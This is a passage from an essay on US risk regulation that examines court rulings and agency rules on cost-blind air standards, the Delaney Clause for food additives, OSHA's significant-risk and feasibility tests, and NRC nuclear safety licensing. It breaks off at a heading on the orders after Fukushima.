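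Their figures for the 2008 lead standard are the midpoints of ranges of estimates, in millions of 2006 dollars a year. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people must wait for it.

| Lead limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Net benefits at a 3% discount rate | Net benefits at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 2,660 | 539 |
| 0.15 (adopted) | 3,825 | −60 |
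| 0.10 | 4,855 | −205 |

The strictest limit is best at a 3 per cent rate, but the weakest is best at 7 per cent. Livermore and Revesz average the two results, which puts the strictest limit ahead at about $2.3 billion. But there is no special reason to think the average is right, and a regulator who used only the higher rate would have loosened the standard. The lead example therefore supports their conclusion only weakly.

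The ozone standard supports it better. Even at the 7 per cent discount rate, EPA estimated in 2015 that the adopted limit of 70 parts per billion would bring net benefits outside California of about $3 billion a year, and that a limit of 65 would bring about $6.5 billion. However, 66 to 71 per cent of the total health benefits came from reductions in particulate matter that would accompany the cuts in ozone. A critic could reply that a tighter particle standard might produce those gains more cheaply. The result also depends on cost estimates. EPA's analysis of its previous standard, set in 2008, had found that standard too strict, and the agency later lowered its estimates of compliance costs.

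Livermore and Revesz suggest two reasons why cost-blind standards may come out too lax. EPA reviews the science one pollutant at a time and misses the benefits of reducing other pollutants at the same time. Officials may also worry about cost without saying so. In 1978, EPA rejected a higher estimate of children's exposure to lead from sources other than air because it would produce an "exceptionally stringent standard", a reason that is hard to explain as a concern about health.

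They propose that EPA calculate both a health-based standard and the one with the greatest net benefits, then adopt whichever is stricter. They argue that under *Whitman*, EPA may consider cost unless doing so would weaken protection. The opinion is hard to read that way, because Scalia wrote that section 109 "unambiguously bars cost considerations" and took "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. Some critics reject cost-benefit analysis itself. Sinden (2016), in *A “Cost-Benefit State”?*, describes the long controversy over putting dollar values on things like good health, although leaving such benefits unpriced would usually favour a weaker standard.

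The comparison covers only five standards, and EPA's analyses considered few alternatives for each. It still gives a good reason to doubt that a law protects people better just because it forbids regulators to consider cost. How well the law protects people depends on the limit the regulator sets, and a regulator who cannot lawfully discuss cost may choose either a cautious limit or a convenient one.

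### Statutes that say little about cost

Section 109 is unusually clear. Under other laws, courts have had to decide what an agency may do when Congress used vague words or did not mention cost.

The D.C. Circuit faced this in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), often called the Vinyl Chloride decision. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act then required limits on hazardous pollutants that gave an "ample margin of safety". Vinyl chloride causes cancer, and nobody knew of a safe level. EPA had based its approach on what technology could achieve. The environmental group that sued argued that the law allowed EPA to consider only health, and that EPA therefore had to require zero emissions, since no safe level was known.

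Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full court, rejected both positions. He held that EPA must first decide, without considering cost, what level is safe, though safe does not mean risk-free. It may then consider cost and feasibility when deciding how large a margin of safety to add. This comes very close to lexical priority, since EPA must set the minimum on health grounds alone and may weigh cost only when adding protection beyond it.

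EPA set numerical risk levels for the two steps in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable. It then tried to keep as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, taking cost into account. Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 to start with limits based on what well-controlled plants achieve, but kept this approach for EPA's later review of the residual risk.

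*Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned a Clean Water Act provision on power stations that draw in river water for cooling and kill fish. The provision required the "best technology available" for minimising environmental harm and did not mention cost. EPA had declined to require the most protective system at existing plants, where it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, roughly nine times as much as the measures EPA chose. The Supreme Court held that EPA could compare costs with benefits. Scalia, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the provision's silence on cost left that choice to the agency.

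*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) went further and required an agency to consider cost. Congress had told EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost, and later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could quantify from cutting the hazardous pollutants were only $4 million to $6 million a year, though the accompanying cuts in other pollutants brought the total to tens of billions. Scalia held that no reasonable agency could call a regulation appropriate without giving some attention to cost. He distinguished section 109, where Congress had expressly named health as the test.

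Sinden reads these decisions narrowly, which is fair given what the Court ordered. *Entergy* allowed a rough comparison of costs and benefits, and *Michigan* left EPA to decide how to account for cost. Neither required the formal analysis, with a dollar value on every effect, that the White House favours. Still, after *Michigan*, a legislature that wants safety to come first shouldn't rely on a word like "appropriate".

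*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. It overruled a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, under which courts had accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Judges must still respect any discretion that Congress clearly gave an agency. *Entergy* had relied on *Chevron*, and so did Livermore and Revesz's proposal. An agency can no longer expect courts to defer to its view of whether a statute's silence on costs permits or forbids considering them.

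Applying the new approach in its ruling on fine particles, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself that section 109 excludes cost and gave no special weight to EPA's changed position. It then deferred to the administrator's choice of 9 micrograms, because the Act leaves the level to his "judgment". This makes it harder for a new administration to reinterpret a standard that excludes cost, though the number remains easier to change.

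### Priority rules and the nondelegation doctrine

Congress can forbid an agency to consider cost, but the law may still give the agency too little guidance. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the Court's opinion in *Whitman* but wrote separately that some decisions may be too important for Congress to delegate, even when it gives the agency an intelligible principle to follow.

Justice Clarence Thomas returned to the subject in *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su*. A contractor had challenged the federal power to set workplace safety standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate", arguing that the phrase gave regulators no real guidance. The Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the law in 2023 by two votes to one, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thomas dissented from that refusal, and Justice Neil Gorsuch also wanted to take the case.

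The full Court then considered the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about fees that telecommunications companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of six, kept the intelligible principle test. She read the law's requirement of "sufficient" funding as setting both a minimum and a maximum, much as Scalia had read "requisite". Gorsuch, Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

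Under this test, priority rules seem fairly secure. Excluding cost can even help, because it removes a factor that an agency might otherwise weigh however it liked. In the Benzene and Cotton Dust cases, which concerned workplace chemicals, Justice William Rehnquist objected to a law that required protection only "to the extent feasible". Scalia pointed out in *Whitman* that Rehnquist would have upheld a law that left economic costs out.

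If the dissenters in *Consumers' Research* won a majority for a stricter test, the stopping-point problem would become a constitutional weakness, since section 109 leaves EPA to decide how many people to protect. A categorical prohibition or a numerical risk limit written into the statute would be safer, because the legislature would already have made the main choice. Opponents of the fine particle standard told the D.C. Circuit that section 109 violates the nondelegation doctrine if it bars EPA from considering cost. The court held that *Whitman* had settled the matter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce left the issue out of the questions in its petition.

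## How much risk triggers the rule for food additives and workplace chemicals

Section 109 lets EPA decide how much pollution is too much. Two other federal laws give regulators less discretion over chemicals that cause cancer, but they set nearly opposite thresholds for action. Under the Delaney Clause in the food law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve an additive once it finds that the substance causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, as the Supreme Court reads it, the workplace regulator must show that a risk is significant before acting, and must then reduce it as far as feasible.

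### The Delaney Clause

Congress adopted the clause for food additives in 1958, at the urging of James Delaney, a New York congressman, and extended it to colours in 1960. Nobody may use a colour additive unless it is listed, and under the 1960 clause an additive "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" if FDA finds, after appropriate tests, that it induces cancer "in man or animal".

The food law gives FDA more discretion over harms other than cancer. The agency considers how much of a colour people are likely to consume, its cumulative effect and the safety factors that experts apply to animal experiments, and then decides whether there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. Agency scientists may also use their judgment in deciding whether a test shows that a substance causes cancer, but once they decide that it does, they can no longer weigh these other factors.

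Arthur Flemming, the health secretary at the time, defended this arrangement before a House committee. He testified that nobody could tell him how to find a safe dose of a carcinogen, so an official with discretion to set one would have had no basis for doing so. Some scientists told the committee that a panel of experts could sensibly allow minute amounts, but the committee decided that this would weaken the clause. Flemming promised that if scientists ever found a way to set safe doses, the administration would ask Congress for the authority to do so, because he thought elected representatives should make that decision.

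The clause came to cover more substances as toxicology advanced, although its wording stayed the same. According to figures the cosmetics industry gave a court, scientists in 1958 knew of four substances that caused cancer in humans. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused it in animals.

### The court's refusal to excuse trivial risks

In June 1985, FDA commissioner Frank Young told a consumer group that the agency could use a de minimis exception to approve ten dyes, including Red No. 3, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* observed that this overturned more than 25 years of interpretation and would make the Delaney clause redundant, since the general safety test already excluded risks that mattered.

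FDA used the exception the following year for two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, in cosmetics applied to the skin. It accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. FDA proposed to treat any risk below 1 in a million as too small to count.

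The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency. Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. A person who ate one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould toxin, every 250 days would run a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer, and the red dye posed one-ninth of that risk. He still held, "with some reluctance", that the clause contained no exception for trivial risks. Unlike the flexible test next to it, the clause required a ban once the agency found that an additive caused cancer, and the House committee had considered and rejected something very close to FDA's proposal.

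FDA also argued that a substance posing only a trivial risk to humans does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it gives rats tumours. Williams answered that this was the same question reworded. Congress knew that laboratories test animals at high doses, and it had made those tests the trigger for the rule.

Williams thought an absolute rule was at least understandable for dyes. The legislators were alarmed about cancer and saw little value in colours. Delaney himself said colours had none "except so-called eye appeal". But the legislators had apparently not considered what manufacturers would use instead. A company barred from using a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer can switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect, which doubles the danger. Williams called this a clear loss for safety and told FDA to take the problem to Congress.

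The word "trivial" fits the orange dye better than the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had used Red No. 19 as heavily as the panel assumed, a risk of 1 in 9 million would have meant about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. For Orange No. 17, the same calculation gives roughly a 1 in 80 chance of a single case. These are worst-case figures, and nobody expected the whole country to use the dyes, but small risks add up across users as they do across plants.

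The cosmetics industry's trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), its brief for the agency that had lost, and the Court declined to hear the case.

### Pesticides in processed food

The Delaney Clause caused more serious trouble for farmers, because the food law treated pesticides differently in raw and processed food. EPA set limits for residues on raw crops, and could allow a carcinogenic one if the benefits of using the pesticide outweighed the risks. When processing concentrated the residue above the raw limit, the law treated the pesticide as a food additive. The clause then applied, so a residue allowed on tomatoes could be illegal in ketchup.

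In 1988 EPA announced that it would tolerate carcinogens in processed food if the risk was negligible, which the Los Angeles Times (1993) described as no more than a one in a million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure. In 1992 a federal appeals court in California rejected this test. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) summarises the case, which concerned four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) that EPA had approved before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. The court held that EPA had to withdraw its approval for their use in processed food.

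William Reilly, EPA's administrator, warned that growers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. Agency officials thought at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, by the agricultural economist Craig Osteen, argued more generally that rules like this one, which forbid comparing a pesticide with its alternatives, can increase both health risks and the cost of growing food. But the four pesticides in the case were a weak example of that danger. A California Farm Bureau spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the state's crops grown for processing did not rely on them much and that farmers could probably find substitutes. He was more worried about which chemicals would be affected next.

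EPA's policy extended the ruling beyond the text of the clause. EPA explained in a notice after the decision that it generally refused to let farmers use a pesticide on a raw crop if the law barred the residue in food made from that crop. This applied a zero-risk rule to fresh produce, for which Congress had chosen a balancing test. Petitioners challenged the policy as unlawful.

### How Congress and FDA narrowed the rule

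Congress had first suspended the clause's effect in 1977, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in male rats fed large amounts of saccharin and FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because FDA had removed its main rival, cyclamate, in 1969. Diabetics and dieters protested. That November, Congress imposed an 18-month moratorium on the ban and required a warning label instead, then renewed the moratorium repeatedly. FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Scientists came to think that the tumours arose by a process that does not operate in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The moratorium therefore looks right in hindsight, although legislators could not have known that when they voted for it.

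The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 ended the pesticide problem by removing pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, and so from the Delaney Clause. Congress and the Clinton administration were debating a "negligible risk" standard by 1993, according to a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, or ACUS (1993), a federal body that advises on procedure. The 1996 Act instead requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to the pesticide, in raw and processed food alike. For most carcinogens, EPA has applied this as a lifetime risk of around 1 in a million, close to the level the court had rejected in 1992.

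The new law raised the trigger from zero to a level farmers could accept, but it still put safety first and was stricter than the old law in several ways. It covers harms other than cancer and normally adds a tenfold safety factor to protect children. It also ended the general balancing of costs and benefits for raw crops. A narrow exemption remains for some existing pesticides, for instance where losing one would seriously disrupt the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk may not exceed ten times the normally permitted level, and the lifetime risk may not exceed twice that level.

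Congress also limited the clause in 1962 for livestock drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), which speeds up growth. Animals may receive a carcinogenic drug as long as an approved test finds no residue in the meat. FDA wanted to treat a very small detected residue as no residue, but the Justice Department concluded in its *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) that FDA could not.

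The agency has had more success with impurities. In November 2026 it withdrew permission to use the solvent methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, because the solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals. The petitioners had also asked FDA to apply the clause to methylene chloride and two other solvents used to extract colours from annatto, paprika and turmeric. FDA refused because any residue would be an impurity in the colour, and the clause applies to the colour as a whole (National Law Review, *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production*, 2026). It withdrew those permissions anyway, because the colour manufacturers' association had shown that industry no longer used the solvents (Food Safety Magazine, *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, 2026). Consumer groups complained that such technicalities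 could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, 2026).

Delay has also weakened the rule, which takes effect only after FDA makes a finding. A petition in 1990 linked the preservative BHA to stomach tumours in animals, and the federal government's toxicology programme has listed it as a carcinogen since 1991. FDA questioned whether the tumours mattered for humans. It opened a full reassessment only in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Targets Food Chemicals* (2026). Yet under the clause, cancer in animals is enough to ban an additive, as FDA itself had insisted a year earlier in a case about a red dye.

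### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 gives sweets, cakes and some medicines a cherry colour. In 1990 the FDA stopped allowing it in cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats, but left its approval for food in place. The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned the agency in 2022, and in January 2025 the FDA announced that it would revoke the approval for food and drugs taken by mouth.

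In the order, published in the Federal Register (2025), FDA found very little danger. Two studies showed that high doses caused thyroid tumours in male rats. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not develop them. The dye appears to cause the tumours by raising a thyroid hormone to which rodents are much more sensitive than people are, and human studies had found no consistent effect on that hormone. FDA put the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8 milligrams. The order calls this a 210-fold margin, although its figures give about 143.

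FDA concluded that the dye met the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but revoked the approval "as a matter of law" because the animal studies satisfied the Delaney Clause. It declined to consider alternatives to a ban. It also saw no need for an advisory committee, since nobody seriously disputed that the dye had caused cancer in male rats. In a public statement, FDA (2025) added that the available science did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. The agency gave food companies two years to reformulate and drug companies three. NewsNation's *Which food dyes are expected to be eliminated in the US?* reported that the agency later called for an earlier food deadline.

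By FDA's account, the ban will prevent few cancers or none. It will also cost fairly little, since other red colours exist, which probably explains why Congress has exempted a sweetener and a large group of pesticides from the clause but never the dyes. Such a rule has some merit, because the petitioners had to prove only one fact, and once they had, no commissioner could weigh it against other considerations. But the rule's simplicity also meant that FDA had to remove a product it considered safe.

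### Benzene and significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, at first had a policy similar to the Delaney Clause. When it found that a workplace chemical caused cancer and could not identify a safe level, it assumed no level was safe and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, a component of petrol that can cause leukaemia, and cut the permitted average concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

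Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA did not estimate how many people were dying from exposure that the old limit allowed, and argued that it did not need to. The new limit would have required about $266 million of investment in equipment and, by OSHA's figures, lowered exposure for roughly 35,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side. He relied on the Act's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe.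 OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit, and that a lower limit would reduce it, before considering feasibility. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on nondelegation grounds.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well think the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

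The risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not say where between them the line falls. The first is also the risk from a single drink, while the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drank five glasses of that water every day for 70 years would drink about 128,000 glasses and face a total risk of about 1 in 7,800. That is much closer to the risk Stevens thought significant than to the one he dismissed.

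He did try to keep OSHA's task manageable. The agency did not need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, thought this inadequate. He argued that the Act did not mention significant risk, and that when science could not measure a danger, the plurality had put the burden of uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

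By 1987 OSHA had better studies, including a follow-up of workers at Ohio plants that made rubber film. It estimated that exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. It then adopted the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had struck down seven years before. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene*, estimated that exposure above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. The range is wide, but it gives some idea of how many deaths resulted from waiting for the evidence.

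### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

Once OSHA has shown that a toxic substance poses a significant risk, the Act requires it to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a lifetime of exposure. Textile manufacturers argued that a standard was feasible only if its benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

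Their case concerned cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave workers permanently short of breath. OSHA had much better evidence than it had for benzene. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about one in twelve, had the most disabling form. OSHA's 1978 standard limited dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making, with looser limits for other work.

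The Supreme Court upheld most of the standard by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan used the dictionary meaning of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". He held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the law, and had put workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore could not weigh them again for each rule. The new Reagan administration had asked the Court to return the standard to OSHA so that the agency could weigh the costs and benefits, but the Court declined.

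Together, the two decisions set a high threshold, since OSHA cannot regulate a toxic substance until it proves a significant risk. It must then keep reducing that risk until it is no longer significant or the industry can do no more.

### How OSHA tests feasibility

A federal appeals court defined feasibility in a 1980 case about lead. A limit is technologically feasible if the typical firm has a reasonable chance of meeting it in most of its operations. OSHA may rely on equipment still in development, so a limit can push an industry to invent. A limit is economically feasible if the costs probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, though some weak firms may close.

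OSHA first checks a rule's cost by comparing the annual expense with the industry's revenue and profit. If the expense is less than 1 per cent of revenue and less than 10 per cent of profit, the agency presumes that the industry can afford it. For an industry with revenue of $20 billion and profits of $1 billion, the presumption applies to costs below $100 million a year. If the cost exceeds either threshold, OSHA looks more closely and asks whether firms could pass it on to customers.

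The 2016 standard for silica shows how this works. Cutting stone or concrete releases silica dust, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. OSHA set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, half the old limit for general industry and about a fifth of the old limit for construction. It reviewed the affected trades one operation at a time and found that water sprays, ventilation and vacuum attachments would let most operations meet the new limit most of the time. Where these controls fell short, workers would wear respirators.

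OSHA estimated that silica still posed a significant risk at 50 micrograms, which under the Act was a reason to set a lower limit. The agency considered 25 but rejected it because most operations could not reliably reach that level with the available equipment. OSHA also calculated that the rule would save more than 600 lives a year and cost about $1 billion, with benefits several times larger, but it could not use that comparison to choose the limit. Industry groups disputed that the limit was feasible for foundries, brickmakers and builders, among others. An appeals court rejected all their objections in 2017.

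### Masur and Posner's attack, and Driesen's defence

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, criticize this method in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). They argue that it produces rules that are too strict in some industries and too weak in others, because whether firms would close is not reliably related to how much good a rule does.

Suppose an industry has 10,000 workers and annual profits of $500 million, and a control costing $40 million a year would halve its workers' lifetime risk of death from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. OSHA would have to require the control because the industry could afford it, although it would prevent 10 deaths in 45 years at about $180 million each. Suppose another industry of the same size has annual profits of only $10 million and cannot raise its prices. A control costing $12 million a year would cut its workers' risk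 from 100 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 and prevent 20 deaths a year, a benefit worth $284 million annually at the official value of a life. OSHA could not require this control because it would bankrupt the industry.

Masur and Posner see no good reason to give factory closures this special status. Losing a job is a real harm, but unlike a fatal cancer, it is usually temporary. A regulator could put a price on unemployment and include it with the other costs. They also find the test vague, since someone has to decide how many closures are too many and where one industry ends and the next begins. Defining an industry narrowly can make a rule look ruinous even when its cost would be small for the broader sector.

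David Driesen of Syracuse University replied in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). He points out that Masur and Posner identify over- and under-regulation by comparing each rule with the result of a cost-benefit analysis, which assumes that the analysis gives the right answer. He defends feasibility as a principle about who bears the burden. Illness and death fall entirely on particular workers, whereas the cost of a dust filter is spread thinly across customers and shareholders. He argues that costs spread this way don't justify leaving someone to die. Mass closures, however, also ruin particular people, so he thinks the law is right to stop short of causing them.

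He also argues that a method based on engineering is easier to carry out than one that needs a dollar value for every uncertain benefit. Regulators can find out what a ventilation system costs and whether it works, but they often can't say how many cancers a given reduction in exposure will prevent. Since OSHA must first show a significant risk, firms are also unlikely to face heavy costs to reduce a trivial one.

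Driesen's account explains why the law might treat the first industry harshly. Spreading $40 million among customers to save ten people is defensible, even if the money could save more people elsewhere. The account is much less convincing for the second industry, where the workers with the most dangerous jobs get the least protection because their employers are poor. Congress could help those workers by paying for the controls or for retraining, but a feasibility limit doesn't require it to. The practical advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the Benzene decision had already required OSHA to estimate the risk.

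### What each trigger costs

The Delaney Clause shows that a rule triggered by any risk at all is hard to maintain once it applies to products people value. Congress intervened to keep saccharin and pesticides available. FDA tried to exempt trivial risks and, when the courts stopped it, relied on an exception for impurities and on delay. The clause survived where the banned product mattered little, even though this meant removing a dye that FDA thought harmless.

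OSHA's significance requirement avoids absurd bans of that kind but slows protection. In 1989 the agency tried to set limits for 428 substances in one rule. An appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Many of the limits OSHA still enforces date from the early 1970s. The Government Accountability Office (2012) found in *Workplace Safety and Health* that OSHA standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. Government scientists recommended the silica limit of 50 micrograms in 1974, forty-two years before OSHA adopted it.

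In all these cases the evidence eventually emerged, mainly because people had fallen ill. Enough Ohio rubber workers died of leukaemia for researchers to count the deaths, and that evidence helped to rescue the benzene standard. For a disaster that has never happened, there is no exposed workforce to follow and perhaps no animal test to run. Stevens allowed agencies to use cautious assumptions, which would help an agency choose between two models of such a risk. But the agency would still have to persuade a court that the risk was probably significant, and both sides could find reputable scientists to support them.

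A zero trigger wouldn't necessarily help either. The Delaney Clause applies only after somebody has shown that a substance causes cancer, so it has no effect on one that nobody has tested. A different part of the same law keeps untested dyes out of food by making every colour illegal until its maker convinces FDA that it is safe. By contrast, OSHA's limits restrict exposure to a workplace chemical only after the agency has proved its case.

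## Nuclear power licensing in the United States and Germany

US law treats nuclear reactors much as it treats new food colours. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, and the applicant has to show that it is safe. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies on these terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before any commercial reactor had operated in the country and therefore before there was any record of commercial accidents. The Act also makes it a crime for private parties to build nuclear weapons. Some proposals to license powerful AI borrow from the Act's treatment of reactors.

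The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants in the United States, a role it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires it to ensure that the use of nuclear material will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate", and the section doesn't mention cost.

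### The 1987 ruling on adequate protection

A company that has already built a reactor has a strong argument for being allowed to run it. The Supreme Court considered this problem in a 1961 case about an experimental reactor near Detroit. Three unions objected that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent its money. The Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and that regulators could not take its investment into account. The trial judge in the Tellico Dam case, by contrast, did take past spending into account. The reactor got its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

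A harder question was when to make already licensed plants install new safety features as engineers invented them, which the NRC calls backfitting. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission criticized the NRC for not systematically considering whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the chairman of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. That year the NRC adopted a rule allowing a backfit only if it substantially increased protection and the increase justified the cost. The rule exempted changes needed for adequate protection, but the NRC said it would still weigh costs if it ever raised the level of protection it considered adequate.

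The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argued that the Act never let the NRC consider cost. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva rejected both this position and the NRC's. He held that under section 182(a), the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it on every plant, without considering economic cost. Under section 161, it may also order improvements beyond that level, and may use strict cost-benefit analysis when doing so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it let cost affect the definition of adequate protection.

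Mikva relied partly on the Act's silence about cost. He also cited a 1973 decision in which the Atomic Energy Commission itself had refused to balance risks against benefits, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". But he added, citing the Benzene case, that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean zero risk.

Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the Delaney Clause opinion the same year, agreed that the NRC could consider cost in the second tier. He gave the example of a safety device that is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require the device everywhere, which might close old plants, or nowhere, which would leave people living near new plants with less protection than they could easily have had.

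Williams thought the majority should not have ruled on the first tier, because the NRC was not claiming authority under section 182(a) to consider cost. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which an expensive precaution saved some lives but losing nuclear power caused more deaths. Ignoring cost might then turn the Act into a "suicide pact". He admitted that Congress could amend the law and that the danger seemed remote. His example still shows a gap in the majority's rule. An agency that considers only whether a plant is safe will not count deaths caused by the plant's absence, though these are also a harm to health.

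### The backfit rule as a decision procedure

The NRC issued a new rule in 1988, and the court upheld it the next year. The rule, 10 CFR 50.109, works as a series of questions about a proposed change to a plant:

1. Does the plant need the change to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or its own written commitments? If so, the NRC can require the change without weighing its cost.
2. If the plant already complies, does it still need the change to provide adequate protection, for instance because of new information? If so, the NRC must require it whatever it costs.
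3. Is the NRC raising the level of protection that it considers adequate? It must again leave cost out.
4. If none of these applies, would the change substantially increase protection, and would the increase justify the direct and indirect costs? The NRC may require the change only if the answer to both is yes.

When several designs would provide adequate protection, the operator can normally choose the cheapest. If the NRC has to specify one, it may consider cost when choosing.

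The plant upgrade in the earlier example would cost $50 million and bring benefits of about $1.4 million a year. If the NRC finds the upgrade necessary for adequate protection, the operator must install it or close the plant. If the NRC finds the plant already adequate, the upgrade reaches the fourth question and fails by a wide margin. The plant and the upgrade are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends almost entirely on where the NRC sets the line for adequate protection.

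Most disputes don't require the NRC to decide where adequate protection ends. The NRC explained in 1988 that it often has to determine only whether a plant complies with its regulations, because it presumes that a plant that does is adequately safe. This makes the standard easier to administer, since inspectors can check a pump against a rule more easily than they can judge the safety of a whole plant. It also means that the standard consists largely of regulations written in the past, which may not cover the next kind of accident.

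### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC has published numerical safety goals for plants, but they don't define adequate protection. Its 1986 policy statement sets two main ones. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. At the death rates of the time, these limits were annual risks of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

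Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and other factors, so NRC staff usually work with two simpler targets. The chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactive material should be below about 1 in 100,000 a year. If a hundred reactors each just met the first target, there would be about a 39 per cent chance of at least one damaged core in fifty years. Most of the radioactive material would stay inside the containment building, as it did at Three Mile Island.

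The historical record gives some reason to distrust such estimates. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima, one core was destroyed for every 2,900 reactor-years, a rate more than three times the American target. However, the reactors differed greatly in design and regulation, and five events are too few to give a reliable rate.

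The goals also cover only part of the harm. At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 150,000 people left their homes. An accident like this could have almost no effect on the calculation of prompt deaths.

The NRC assumed that its existing regulations already provided adequate protection. It used the goals to judge whether further safety was worth pursuing, not as a condition for holding a licence. Staff now use them to screen out proposed upgrades that would reduce the risk too little. The NRC has therefore published numbers only for the tier beyond adequate protection, where it may consider cost.

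### The orders after Fukushima

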